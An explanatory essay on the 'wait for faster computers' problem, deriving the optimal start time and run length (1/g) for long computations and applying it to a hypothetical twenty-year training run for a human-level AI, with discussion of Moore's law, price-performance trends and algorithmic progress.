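# When to start a long computation if computers keep getting faster, and what this means for training AI

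## The claim that waiting can finish a computation sooner

For decades, the computing speed that a given sum of money buys has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor every year. This growth affects when to begin a computation that will take many years. A machine bought today will never get faster, while newer machines keep improving, so someone who starts later on a better machine may finish the same computation before someone who started earlier.

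The argument applies to long AI training runs. A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from data, and its length here means calendar time from start to finish. Suppose researchers knew how to train a human-level AI, one that can do roughly what a human mind can do, but the run would take 20 years on the best machine they can afford. An early team buys that machine and starts today, while a late team keeps its money, buys a faster machine some years later and runs the same computation on it. If the speed that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, the late team can finish about seven years from today, when the early team will be about a third of the way through.

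A smaller job makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take a computation that needs 10 years on today's machine, with the same 18-month doubling. A team that starts 18 months from now has a machine twice as fast, so its run takes 5 years and ends 6.5 years from now. That beats an immediate start by three and a half years. Waiting longer still helps, up to a point:

| Wait (years) | Speed of the machine | Length of the run (years) | Finish (years from now) |
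|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2× | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4× | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 4.5 | 8× | 1.25 | 5.75 |
| 6 | 16× | 0.63 | 6.63 |

Every 18 months of waiting halves the time the run takes. The first 18 months shorten a ten-year run by five years, and the next 18 months shorten it by another two and a half. A third 18-month wait would save only a year and a quarter, so the team would finish later than if it had started after the second. The best time to start is therefore a little over three years from now.

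Let N be the size of the job, in years on a machine bought today, s the wait before starting, L the length of the run once it starts, and g the growth rate of computer speed. Then L = N × e^(−gs), so the run gets shorter as the wait gets longer, and the job finishes at s + L. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues used this model in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* to find the best time to start a scientific calculation. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues applied much the same reasoning to AI in *The longest training run* (2022).

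### What the argument needs

Plenty of long computations should start at once, because the argument only works under certain conditions. There are four main ones.

1. Machines improve exponentially, at a rate the team can count on. The trend does not have to last for the whole length of the job. It has to last until the team buys its machine, which in the ten-year example is a little over three years. Real progress is lumpier than the formula, though, because chips arrive in generations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, found that the performance an average dollar of AI-chip spending bought grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia. A team that held its money back through the flat stretch, and bought at the end of it, gained almost nothing for the delay.

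2. The team has a fixed budget and spends it once, on hardware that it owns. If the budget grew during the wait, waiting would pay even better. Renting changes the problem altogether. A team that rents can hire a very large number of chips for a very short time, and Sevilla and colleagues expect such a team to hold off for as long as it can and then train briefly, just before its deadline.

3. The job stays on the machine where it began. Imagine that the early team could move its half-finished work, free of charge, to each new machine as it came out. It would then always be as fast as the late team and would have a head start as well, so nobody could overtake it. Moving a training run is technically possible: engineers can save the state of the model, stop, and resume on other hardware. What holds the early team back in the simple story is money, since it has already spent its whole budget.

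4. The job speeds up in full with the hardware, so that twice the speed per dollar means half the time. This used to come almost for free. Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore’s Law* describes how, before the turn of the millennium, a scientist who wanted a computer more than twice as fast needed only to wait two years. In 2005 clock speeds (the rate at which a processor's transistors switch on and off) levelled off, because faster chips produced more heat than air could cheaply carry away. Manufacturers put the extra transistors into additional cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. More cores help only if the work splits into parts that can run side by side. Training runs mostly do split this way, which makes the condition less of a worry for AI than for a calculation where every step needs the result of the step before.

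The story also assumes that only the finishing date matters. It ignores the drawbacks of the late team's idle years and the value of whatever the early team learns from a half-finished run. It further assumes that the job itself stays fixed. If researchers find a way to reach the same result with less computation while the late team waits, N shrinks and the late team's advantage grows.

### Moore's law and the 18-month doubling

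People who make the argument usually base the exponential growth on Moore's law, which originally described the number of components on a chip. In 1965 a magazine asked Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. Moore (2006) recounts in *Moore's Law at 40* that he plotted the few chips he had data for, from a single transistor in 1959 to a device with about sixty components in 1965. The number had roughly doubled every year. He extended the line for another decade, to about sixty thousand components, and the industry followed it more closely than he had expected.

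In 1975 Gordon Moore slowed his forecast for the number of components on a chip to a doubling every two years. Part of the past gain had come from reducing wasted space in chip layouts, and he thought designers had almost none left to remove. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, the number of transistors on the largest commercial processors grew by 41% a year between 1971 and 2015, almost exactly the pace he had forecast.

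Neither of Moore's own figures is 18 months. That number comes from David House, an Intel executive. Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law* points out that it was a separate claim about the overall performance of chips, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. The reasoning was that chips were gaining both more transistors and faster ones, so performance should grow faster than the transistor count. People came to call this claim Moore's Law too, and in 2006 Moore remarked that the name had been applied to nearly any exponential change in technology.

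An early AI forecast, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), used the looser version of Moore's law, in which processor speed doubles every 18 months, to estimate when supercomputers would match the human brain. On his highest estimate of the brain's computing power, the date was 2015 if speed doubled every 12 months and 2024 if it doubled every 18. In a note, Bostrom admitted that it is "not clear what, exactly, Moore's law says", and proposed restating it as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

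The argument for waiting relies on this restated form of the law because a job's finish time depends on how much speed the team's budget will buy on the day of purchase. A team cannot work out that time from a transistor count, or from the speed of the world's fastest computer if it cannot afford one. Gottbrath and colleagues therefore assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

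### Price-performance

The usual name for speed per dollar is price-performance. Researchers measure it by counting FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer. They measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) on a machine that performs 10^16 FLOP per second takes 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. If the same money buys twice the speed, the run takes 1.6 years.

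Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) covers the graphics chips that do most AI training and measures their operations per second per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. The speeds are theoretical peaks for one standard number format, while AI training typically uses less precise formats that run faster. Our World in Data notes that the price excludes electricity, cooling and the building. These simplifications don't undermine the argument for waiting, which depends on how fast the ratio grows and hardly at all on its level. However, the omitted costs would matter if they followed a different trend. For example, if electricity use per operation fell more slowly than chip prices per operation, the amount of computation that a budget covering both could buy would grow more slowly than chip performance per dollar.

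Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so it measures what the average dollar bought rather than the best value available. The 18-month doubling time assumed in 1999 corresponds to growth of 59% a year. This is somewhat faster than the central estimate but within the interval, so 18 months is still a reasonable round number for AI hardware.

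### Doubling time, yearly percentage and growth rate

Three descriptions of the same growth have now appeared, and mixing them up leads to wrong answers. The doubling time, d, is the number of years in which speed doubles. The yearly percentage, p, compares speed at the end of a year with speed at the start. The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate, the one that belongs in the exponent of e^(gt). The conversions are:

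- g = ln 2 / d, where ln 2 is about 0.693
- p = e^g − 1
- g = ln(1 + p)

If speed doubles every 18 months, d is 1.5, so g = 0.693 / 1.5 = 0.462. Over a year, speed multiplies by e^0.462 = 1.59, a gain of 59%. This percentage is larger than g because growth compounds within the year. Growth between March and December builds on the speed already gained by March.

The waiting argument depends most on the e-folding time, 1/g, which is the time speed takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). If speed doubles every 18 months, the e-folding time is 1 / 0.462 = 2.16 years, or 26 months. Using the yearly percentage increase, 59%, in place of g gives 1 / 0.59 = 1.7 years, which is more than five months too short.

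| Trend | Doubling time (years) | Gain per year | g | 1/g (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, forecast of 1965 | 1 | 100% | 0.693 | 1.44 |
| Speed per dollar, assumption of 1999 | 1.5 | 59% | 0.462 | 2.16 |
| AI-chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.7 | 49% | 0.399 | 2.51 |
| Transistors per chip, forecast of 1975 | 2 | 41% | 0.347 | 2.89 |

Published figures come in all of these forms and others. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, can show the chip trend as a factor of 1.49 a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years or 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Each of these must be converted to get g, which is 0.399 for this trend. The uncertainty range of 36% to 66% a year puts 1/g between 2.0 and 3.3 years.

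### Two versions of the rule

The general rule is to start when the run will take 1/g. This is easy to confuse with waiting 1/g and then starting, which is not correct in general. The correct rule appears in a sample program for Frink, a programming language for calculations with units, which puts off the start until the projected running time falls below d / ln 2, which equals 1/g.

In the ten-year example, a team that waits 2.16 years gets a machine 2.72 times as fast, so its run takes 3.68 years and ends 5.84 years from now. A team that waits until the run will take 2.16 years starts after 3.31 years and finishes after 5.48, more than four months earlier. The mistake of waiting 2.16 years regardless of the job's length is worse for a short job, because the team can finish later than if it had started today. A three-year job started after 2.16 years takes 1.10 years to run and finishes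 3.27 years from now. Under the correct rule, the team waits eight or nine months and finishes after 2.87 years. A job that would take less than 1/g on today's machine should start today.

The best run length is therefore 26 months for every job large enough to be worth delaying, and a larger N only lengthens the best wait. The two versions agree only when N is e times 1/g, or about 5.9 years at this rate of improvement, so testing the wrong one on a job of about that size would not reveal the error.

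All of this concerns a fixed-job problem, in which the amount of work is given and the team wants to finish as early as possible. Sevilla and colleagues start from a fixed-deadline problem, in which the finishing date is given and the team wants to do as much work as possible by then. The best run again lasts 1/g, but "wait 1/g" is clearly wrong here. If the deadline is ten years away and the doubling time is 18 months, the team should wait nearly eight years and compute for the last 26 months.

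## The 1999 calculation by astronomers in Arizona

In December 1999, five people at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory worked out when a scientist with a fixed budget should buy a computer and begin a large calculation. The paper by Gottbrath and colleagues is half a joke, but its mathematics holds up. They call the waiting "slacking", suggest spending the time at the beach, and mention in a footnote that the paper took two days to write.

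The advice to wait is older than the 1999 calculation. In August 1992 the computer engineer Gordon Bell argued that spending over $100 million on one computer was unwise, partly because software could not yet make good use of such large parallel machines. In his own summary, on Microsoft Research's *Supercomputing & The CyberInfrastructure*, he recommends waiting while Moore's law makes the machine cheaper, and investing in software tools and research. This leaves open how long to wait, and since the machine gets cheaper every year, a buyer who took the advice literally would never buy one. Gottbrath and colleagues worked out when to stop waiting.

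### Deriving the best start

They count time in months and look for the wait that makes the finishing time as early as possible:

finish = s + N × e^(−gs)

The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to s is zero:

1 − gN × e^(−gs) = 0

Since N × e^(−gs) is just the run length, L, this equation reduces to 1 − gL = 0. From there the results follow in a few lines:

- Best run length: L = 1/g
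- Best wait: s = ln(gN) / g
- Finishing time: (1 + ln(gN)) / g

The second derivative, g²N × e^(−gs), is always positive, so this point is a minimum. If N is smaller than 1/g, the logarithm is negative and no positive wait satisfies the equation. Any wait then delays the finish, so the team should start at once. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, this threshold is 26 months.

The derivative compares a short delay with the time it saves. If a team that is ready to start waits a little longer, the machine gets faster by a fraction g × delay, which shortens the run by g × L × delay. The team finishes sooner by waiting as long as this saving is larger than the delay, which is true while L exceeds 1/g. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, one more month of waiting takes about 3.8% off the run. On a 40-month run that saves a month and a half, so the delay is worthwhile. On a 26-month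 run it saves almost exactly a month, and on a 12-month run only about two weeks.

The paper's worked example is a 41.2-month job, for which the best wait is exactly one year. After waiting, the group buys a machine 1.59 times as fast and computes for 26 months. It finishes after 38 months, 3.25 months earlier than if it had started immediately. Gottbrath and colleagues measure such gains by dividing the time an immediate start would take by the total time, including the wait. This ratio is only 1.09 here, but 1.83 for the ten-year job.

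Job size has little effect on the finishing time, because N appears only inside a logarithm. Doubling the job delays the finish by one doubling time, 18 months. For a calculation that would take about 2,200 years on today's machine, the formula gives a wait of 15 years, by which time machines are 1,024 times as fast, followed by the usual 26-month run. The calculation finishes in about 17 years, provided the trend lasts for the first 15. Investing in software, as Bell suggested, also helps by a logarithmic amount, so for a job well above the threshold, a program that needs half as many operations finishes 18 months sooner.

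A team doesn't need to hit the best start date exactly, because the finish date changes little near it. Starting six months too early delays the finish by about 23 days, and starting six months too late delays it by about 20. These delays are the same for every job worth postponing by at least six months, since every such job takes 26 months to run from its best start. A ten-year job started one year too early therefore loses the same 3.25 months as the job in the worked example.

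The paper concludes from its formula that calculations below the 26-month threshold should have started in the past. For a 12-month job, the best wait is minus 20 months. If the group had bought a machine 20 months ago, it would have been less than half as fast as today's, and the run would have taken 26 months, ending about six months from now. A run started today would take 12 months. Gottbrath and colleagues set this case aside because it would require "anti-slack", and the practical advice is still to start immediately. They also note that jobs below the threshold finish in the order in which they start. A later team can overtake an earlier one only if the earlier team starts a run longer than 26 months.

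### How long a team can wait and still break even

The paper actually begins with a different question: how long can a group put off the work and still finish no later than if it had started at once? The answer comes from setting the finishing time equal to N and rearranging:

N = s / (1 − e^(−gs))

If a job would take three years on a current machine, waiting 18 months to start it saves no time. Machines are twice as fast by then, so the run takes 18 months and the job ends three years from now, just as it would have without the wait. Any shorter wait finishes the job sooner, and the best wait is about eight and a half months.

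Gottbrath and colleagues got the 26-month threshold from this equation before they looked for the best wait. For a very short wait, 1 − e^(−gs) is almost equal to gs, so N approaches 1/g, which is 26 months. If a job is shorter than this, any wait makes it finish later. They found this reassuring, because if some delay made every job finish sooner, "we would never get anything done".

The astronomers' example is a 40-month job. A group could compute for 40 months, or it could "go to the beach for 2 years", buy a new computer and finish at the same time. The exact break-even wait is 24.3 months, which leaves a run of 15.7 months, somewhat longer than the year they allow. They also misread their graph. They write that a group that waits ten months finishes this job five months ahead of one that starts now, but their formula gives 2.8 months, which is within a day of the most that any wait can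 save on this job.

The table gives the results for several jobs at an 18-month doubling, with all times in months.

| Job on today's machine | Best wait | Finish | Time saved | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | none |
| 36 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 40 | 11.2 | 37.2 | 2.8 | 24.3 |
| 60 | 21.7 | 47.7 | 12.3 | 51.9 |
| 120 | 39.7 | 65.7 | 54.3 | 118.8 |

Jobs just above the threshold gain very little from waiting. A three-year job gains about six weeks, and an astronomer might reasonably give that up to have a working computer from the start. A ten-year job gains four and a half years, and its break-even wait is nearly ten years. A group could wait that long, run the whole calculation in the last five and a half weeks, and finish at the same time as a group that had been computing all along.

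### When the best wait is 1/g

The best wait is ln(gN) / g, which equals 1/g only when ln(gN) = 1, that is, when gN = e. At an 18-month doubling, the two versions of the rule therefore agree only for a job of 5.9 years. For that job, the wait and the run both last 26 months, which may be why people confuse them.

The paper's 41.2-month job shows how much the confusion matters. A group that waits 26 months instead of 12 gets a machine 2.72 times as fast and needs only 15.2 months for the run. It finishes after 41.1 months, about three days before a group that never waited, so it loses almost all the gain from waiting. For any job smaller than 1.58 times 1/g, or 41.1 months, waiting 1/g is worse than starting immediately.

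### Improvement that is not exponential

The reasoning about small delays also holds when the growth rate changes. Let R be the speed of the machines on sale at some future moment, relative to today's, and R′ the rate at which R is rising. A run started at that moment takes L = N/R, and the growth rate is R′/R. The derivative of the finishing time is 1 − L × R′/R, which is zero when L equals R/R′. So the general rule is to start when the run length has fallen to the inverse of the growth rate at that time. Sevilla and colleagues reach the same condition for the fixed-deadline problem.

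If, for example, progress slows while a team is waiting and the doubling time goes from 18 months to 36, the threshold rises from 26 months to 52. A team whose run would now take 40 months should then start immediately, though it had good reason to keep waiting under the old trend.

Linear growth is the clearest contrast. If each year adds half of today's speed, machines are 1.5 times as fast as today's after one year, twice as fast after two and three times as fast after four. The percentage gain shrinks each year, so the threshold keeps rising. If a is the yearly gain as a share of today's speed, then R = 1 + as and the best run length is the square root of N/a. For an eight-year job with a = 0.5, the best run length is four years. The team waits two years for a machine twice as fast and finishes after six. For a 32-year job, the team would wait six years and run the job for eight, finishing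 after 14.

Quadrupling the size of the job thus doubled the best run length. If computer speed had instead grown exponentially, doubling every 18 months, the best run would have been 26 months for both jobs, and the larger one would have started three years later. Only exponential improvement gives jobs of every size the same maximum run length. If machines improve in some other way, a very long run can be the right choice for a very large job.

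The general rule can fail when progress comes in jumps. Between two generations of chips the growth rate may be close to zero, so a team following the rule would start even if a much better chip were due next month. The team then has to compare the two finishing dates directly. If a run would take a time L on current chips, and a chip k times as fast arrives after a time w, waiting finishes the run sooner when w is less than L × (1 − 1/k). For a chip twice as fast, the limit is half of L, so a team facing a 24-month run should wait if the chip is due within 12 months.

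### How scientists used the result

Travis Metcalfe, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, compared his project with the 26-month threshold. He was studying white dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, through their pulsations, much as seismologists use earthquakes to study the inside of the Earth. Each model of a star took about a minute to compute, and one search for the best fit needed hundreds of thousands of models (Metcalfe 2001, *Computational Asteroseismology*). He therefore linked 64 stripped-down PCs, at a total cost of about $25,000, into a machine about 60 times as fast as one of them.

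Metcalfe cites the Arizona paper in his conclusions and reports that his calculations fell below the threshold. He writes that he was better off than if he had spent a year at the beach before building the machine. He checked this after the fact, because he had planned the computer in 1998, before the paper existed. He still used the rule correctly, since it compares the length of the run on a computer available at the time with 1/g.

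His experience also illustrates two things that the formula leaves out. The first is upgrading. Processor speeds had quadrupled since he finished the machine, and he regretted buying motherboards that could not take the newer chips. Boards costing a few hundred dollars more would have let him nearly triple the machine's speed in 2001 for just the price of the processors. Upgrading can greatly weaken the case for waiting. If a group starts the 40-month job today and cheaply doubles its machine's speed after 18 months, the remaining 22 months of work take 11, and the group finishes after 29 months. The best plan without upgrades takes 37 months.

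The formula also leaves out what a scientist learns along the way. Metcalfe began by fitting three properties of the star GD 358. The fit was good enough for him to extend the search to five properties, and the remaining mismatch led him to explore changes in the star's internal structure. He could not have specified that last calculation at the beginning. The formula treats N as known, but in exploratory research scientists decide what to compute partly from the results of early runs.

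*The Future of Computational Asteroseismology* presents parallel computing as a way around the limit that Moore's law sets. This works for a scientist who can add processors, by finding more money or borrowing time on a shared machine. It doesn't help a team that has already spent its whole budget on processors, because the length of its run already reflects the benefit of working in parallel. That team can get more speed for the same money only by waiting.

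Daan Frenkel, a chemist at the University of Cambridge, used the argument for a more serious purpose. His paper *Simulations* (Frenkel, 2012) has a section called "When not to compute", about scientists who want to set a record or to beat their competitors to solving a problem slightly beyond the reach of current computers. Frenkel accepts that being first can be a good reason to run a massive simulation, but he asks how much time a group should be willing to spend on one.

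He imagines two groups. One starts at once on the most powerful computer available, and the other waits for a faster one. Using an e-folding time of 2.17 years, he gets the same threshold as the Arizona astronomers and the same formula for the finishing time. He concludes that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. If both groups know the rule, they will start on the same day and tie. Even in a race to finish first, neither group has a reason to start earlier, because it would finish later.

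Frenkel calls the calculation "very oversimplified". He assumes, "somewhat unrealistically", that nobody upgrades the computer after choosing it. He also stresses that the 2.17-year threshold refers to wall-clock time, the time that passes on an ordinary clock, and not processor time, which adds up the hours of all the processors. Two years of computing on Metcalfe's cluster did the work of about 120 years on one of its PCs, but a two-year run is still below the threshold because only wall-clock time counts.

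Another problem with the 2.17-year threshold is that it assumes computing power doubles every 18 months. Frenkel gives his groups unlimited access to the most powerful computer of the day, and such machines have improved faster than that. He estimates that computing power grew by a factor of about 10^15 in 60 years, which is a doubling every 14 or 15 months and would lower the threshold to 21 months. Bell writes that supercomputers doubled in performance every year for 50 years because people kept building larger ones. At that rate, the threshold would be 17 months. But larger machines also cost more, so a group with a fixed budget can't count on this faster growth.

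Frenkel's last caveat is that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. For general-purpose computers, it largely has failed. *HPC In An AI World*, a 2026 post on high-performance computing, says that by 2023 the automatic doubling of general-purpose performance every few years had "clearly ended". Progress now depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic a job needs.

In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026) compare three generations of Nvidia chips. Scientific simulations have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer. The peak speed for standard 64-bit arithmetic was 33.5 trillion operations per second on the 2022 chip, 40 trillion on the 2024 one and 33 trillion on the 2026 one. Over the same period, the peak for 16-bit arithmetic rose from 989 trillion to 4,000 trillion.

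These figures give only a rough idea of the threshold, because they measure speed per chip and the waiting argument depends on speed per dollar. If chip prices had stayed the same, the 16-bit figures would imply a doubling about every two years and a threshold of 2.9 years. For a calculation limited by 64-bit arithmetic, the growth rate would be about zero, so no run, even one of ten years, would be long enough to justify waiting. A calculation limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory would be different, because that speed rose more than fourfold between the 2022 and 2026 chips.

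Scientists can also change the arithmetic their programs use. Dongarra and colleagues expect future programs to do most of their operations in low precision and use a little 64-bit work to correct errors and certify the result. On the 2026 chip, the peak 16-bit speed is about 120 times the peak 64-bit speed. A real program would get only part of that gain, but even a tenfold speed-up is as much as five years of waiting would give at the rate Gottbrath and colleagues assumed.

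## A twenty-year training run for a human-level AI

People take about twenty years to grow up. A human-level AI would take about as long to train if it had to take in as much experience as a person does, and if the best machine its developers could afford ran it no faster than a human brain works. We assume both conditions for now, so the early and late teams each face a job of N = 20 years.

The table gives the late team's best plan at four rates of improvement, calculated with the Arizona astronomers' formulas. The last column shows when the team would finish if it followed the misworded rule and waited 1/g. All times are in years.

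| Improvement per year | Best wait | Run | Finish | Finish after waiting 1/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59× (doubling in 18 months) | 4.8 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 1.49× | 5.2 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| 1.35× | 6.0 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 1.35×, with 3× algorithmic progress | 2.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

The 1.49× figure is Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023, and 1.35× is a more cautious estimate of hardware progress. The bottom row adds algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that reduce the computation needed for the same result. It assumes that this computation falls to a third every year. Multiplying 1.35 by 3 gives a yearly speedup of 4.05×, so g is ln 4.05, or 1.40.

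If speed doubles every 18 months, the early team has done 24% of the work by the time the late team buys its machine. The new machine is 9.2 times as fast. The late team catches up after seven months, when both are 27% done, and finishes when the early team still has 13 years to go.

The early team would have little reason to carry on. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that a new AI could copy the learned connection strengths of an older one and perform just as well without repeating the training. The early team's remaining 13 years of computing would therefore produce only the equivalent of a model that the late team already has and could share. The early run would keep its value only if the late team refused to share that model.

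### What the misworded rule costs

A team that waits 1/g years starts on machines e times as fast as today's, so its run takes 20/e years, or 7.4 years, in every row of the table. Faster progress shortens the wait but not the run. The mistake delays the finish by 1.4 years if machines improve by 1.35× a year and by 2.5 years if speed doubles every 18 months.

With algorithmic progress included, it delays the finish by five years. The team would start after less than nine months and then compute for more than seven years. If the team waited another 20 months, the run would take less than nine months.

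Smaller errors in the start date also delay the finish more when progress is fast. At the combined rate in the bottom row, starting six months too early delays the finish by 2.7 months, compared with about 23 days if speed doubles every 18 months.

### If progress is slower than expected

The late team is relying on the trend to last for 4.8 years. Suppose it stops after two, when machines are 2.5 times as fast as today's. The run would then take 7.9 years. If the late team noticed the change and started immediately, it would finish 9.9 years from now. If it still waited 4.8 years as planned, it would finish after 12.7 years, more than seven years ahead of the early team. It would lose only if machines became less than a third faster over the 4.8 years.

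A job this large leaves plenty of room for error, but the finishing date still depends heavily on the forecast. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an analysis of how long growth in AI experiments can continue, estimates that the cost of computing falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At the fast end of that range, the late team would wait 4.2 years and finish after 6.0. At the slow end, it would wait 7.0 years and finish after 12.2, with a best run of 5.2 years, three times as long as at the fast end.

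### Better methods also help the early team

Better training methods can run on machines that people already own, though the bottom row of the table includes them only with the new machine. The early team could abandon its run, keep its computer and start again with better methods.

If the computation needed falls to a third each year, the early team should restart after 2.8 years. It would then finish after 3.7 years, only seven and a half months behind the late team. It would throw away 2.8 years of training, but it would have had a computer to experiment on during that time. When most of the improvement comes from methods, buying a machine early does little harm, but committing it to one long run and refusing to stop does much more.

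Methods have sometimes improved even faster than this. *AI and efficiency*, a 2020 study by OpenAI, estimates that the Go program AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor from a year earlier, with an eighth of the computation. The study also found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a design from three years earlier at machine translation with 61 times less training computation.

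If a twenty-year job got the same improvements, a team using the same computer could wait a year for the first and finish after 3.5 years, or wait three years for the second and finish after 3.3. But these were advances on narrow tasks, and no one could have predicted when they would come. An undiscovered method is much harder to plan around than a chip that a manufacturer has announced.

### Moving the run to newer machines

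Now suppose that the early team always moves its half-finished run to the newest machine, without delay, while spending the same amount every year. It might do this by renting, if rents fall in line with purchase prices. Its speed after t years is e^(gt) times today's, so the work it has done by then is:

(e^(gt) − 1) / g

The run ends when this equals N, at time ln(1 + gN) / g. If speed doubles every 18 months, the run takes 5.0 years. Now the run that starts immediately finishes almost two years before the late team's.

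However, the team that keeps upgrading also spends more, because old machines lose value as new ones improve. Even if the team could always sell its old machine at the current price for its speed, staying up to date would cost 46% of the original price every year. Over five years, that is 2.3 times the late team's budget. With that much money, the late team would finish after about 5.1 years, so nearly all of the upgrading team's lead comes from its larger budget.

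A single free switch helps less. The best time to switch is about four and a half years from now, when the team has done 23% of the work and a new machine is about eight times as fast. The rest of the run takes 1.9 years, so the team finishes after 6.4 years, six and a half months ahead of the late team. But the new machine costs money, and by then the old one would sell for only about an eighth of its price. A team that can afford two machines does better to wait 3.3 years, buy both at once and run the job across them, finishing 5.5 years from now.

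The same reasoning shows that a team with a fixed budget should spend it all on the same day. A dollar spent after s years does work proportional to e^(gs) × (T − s) by the finishing date T. Every dollar therefore does the most work if the team spends it 1/g years before T.

Splitting the budget can still be worthwhile, even though it delays the finish. A team that spends half of it today and half at the best later date, and keeps both machines on the job, finishes after 8.0 years instead of 7.0. If it spends only a tenth of the budget today, it loses less than two months. That short delay is worth accepting, because the team can discover its mistakes on a smaller computer before making the main purchase, which it can make only once.

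### Work that faster machines do not shorten

Some of the twenty years might take just as long on any computer. An AI that learned to manage projects by managing real ones would have to wait for each project to succeed or fail. Training is also partly sequential, because each update to the model's parameters builds on the one before. More chips let each update use more data, but they can't start the next update until the current one is finished.

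Suppose that five of the twenty years are like this and are spread through the run. The finishing time becomes:

s + 5 + 15 × e^(−gs)

The best wait is now 4.2 years. Faster machines then cut 15 years of the run to the usual 2.2, but the other five years remain, so the run lasts 7.2 years. The team finishes after 11.4 years, still more than eight years sooner than if it had started immediately. The 26-month limit therefore applies only to the part of the job that speeds up with the hardware.

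A larger fixed part further weakens the case for waiting. If ten of the twenty years cannot be shortened, the earliest possible finish is 15.5 years from now. If the fixed part is about 17.8 years or more, the rest is below the 26-month threshold and the team should start today.

The order of the work can matter as much as the amount. If the slow part is collecting data, and the team can do it before buying the large machine, it can collect the data while it waits for faster computers. The team spends five years collecting data while computers improve by a factor of ten, then does the remaining 15 years of computing in a year and a half. It finishes after 6.5 years, nearly five years earlier than if the slow steps were spread through the run.

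### Buying more chips instead of waiting

With 9.2 times as much money, the early team could buy enough chips today to match the speed that the late team waits 4.8 years to get. It would then finish in 2.2 years, if the work divides well among that many chips.

AI developers have relied heavily on this alternative. According to AI Impacts, the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months, or about tenfold a year. Since the cost of computing took at least four years to fall tenfold, most of this growth must have come from larger budgets and longer runs. If a developer's available speed grew tenfold a year, a job that would take twenty years if started now would take two if started a year later.

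The roboticist Hans Moravec doubted that anyone would spend so much on an artificial mind. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and he expected their owners to keep them for scientific problems they could not solve otherwise. AI researchers would have to wait for cheaper computers. In his view, machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000.

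This reason for waiting is unrelated to finishing sooner, and it is hard to reconcile with another part of the same essay. Moravec observed that developers had spent months or years training programs to understand text and speech, but that every customer's copy came "fully educated". A developer can therefore spread the cost of training over all the copies, so it may be worth training on a very expensive machine even if each copy has to run on a cheap one.

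He expected robot makers to do that, perhaps with a factory supercomputer 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot. If the robot's computer ran a mind at human speed, the supercomputer could get through twenty years of experience in about a week. Training would take twenty years only if the developers used a machine no more powerful than the one that runs the finished AI, or if the learning had to happen in real time.

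### Would the finished AI think ten times as fast as a person?

The waiting argument has also been used to predict how quickly a human-level AI would run, in a comment on *AI boxing for hardware bound agents*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. The post is about "hardware-bound" AI, where researchers know the right algorithm well in advance but are held back by the enormous amount of computing and data needed for training.

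The commenter assumes that computer speed doubles every 18 months and that developers have a fixed budget. To get as much computing as possible by a fixed date, they should buy their computer about two years before it, so an AI limited by hardware will have trained for about two years. If it needed as much experience as a person gets in 20 years, its computer must have run it at about ten times human speed.

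The late team in the twenty-year example shows where the ten comes from. The early team's machine runs the AI at human speed, so training takes 20 years. The late team's machine is 9.2 times as fast, so the AI gets the same 20 years of experience in 2.2 years.

#### Two sums behind the two-year figure

The commenter describes the two years in two ways and presents them as equivalent. In one description, a program has always run on the newest machine available at a given price. Older machines were slower, so each earlier year adds less, and all past computing adds up to 1/g years on today's machine. This is 2.16 years if speed doubles every 18 months.

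The other description is of a single machine bought 1/g, or 2.16 years, before the finishing date. It runs until then at only 1/e, or 37%, of the speed of a machine on sale at the end, so it does as much computing as that newer machine would do in 0.80 years. This is little more than a third of the total in the first description, where 2.16 years is the amount of computing, measured in time on the newer machine.

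The AI runs about ten times as fast as a human in both cases, but on different machines. With a single purchase, it runs at 9.2 times human speed on the old machine that trained it, and would run at about 25 times human speed on a new machine of the same price. With constant renewal, it runs at 9.2 times human speed on the newest machine. In both cases, it would keep getting faster as hardware improved. Bostrom made the same point when he wrote that a hardware upgrade after 18 months would let a human-level AI think twice as fast.

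#### Trying a hundred versions

The commenter then supposes that the developers train 100 versions of the AI and keep the best. Fitting 2,000 subjective years into the same two years requires hardware that can run the AI at about 1,000 times human speed. The arithmetic is right, but the job is also 100 times as large. On the same budget, the best time to wait before starting rises from 4.8 years to 14.8, and the AI would be faster because hardware had improved for ten more years.

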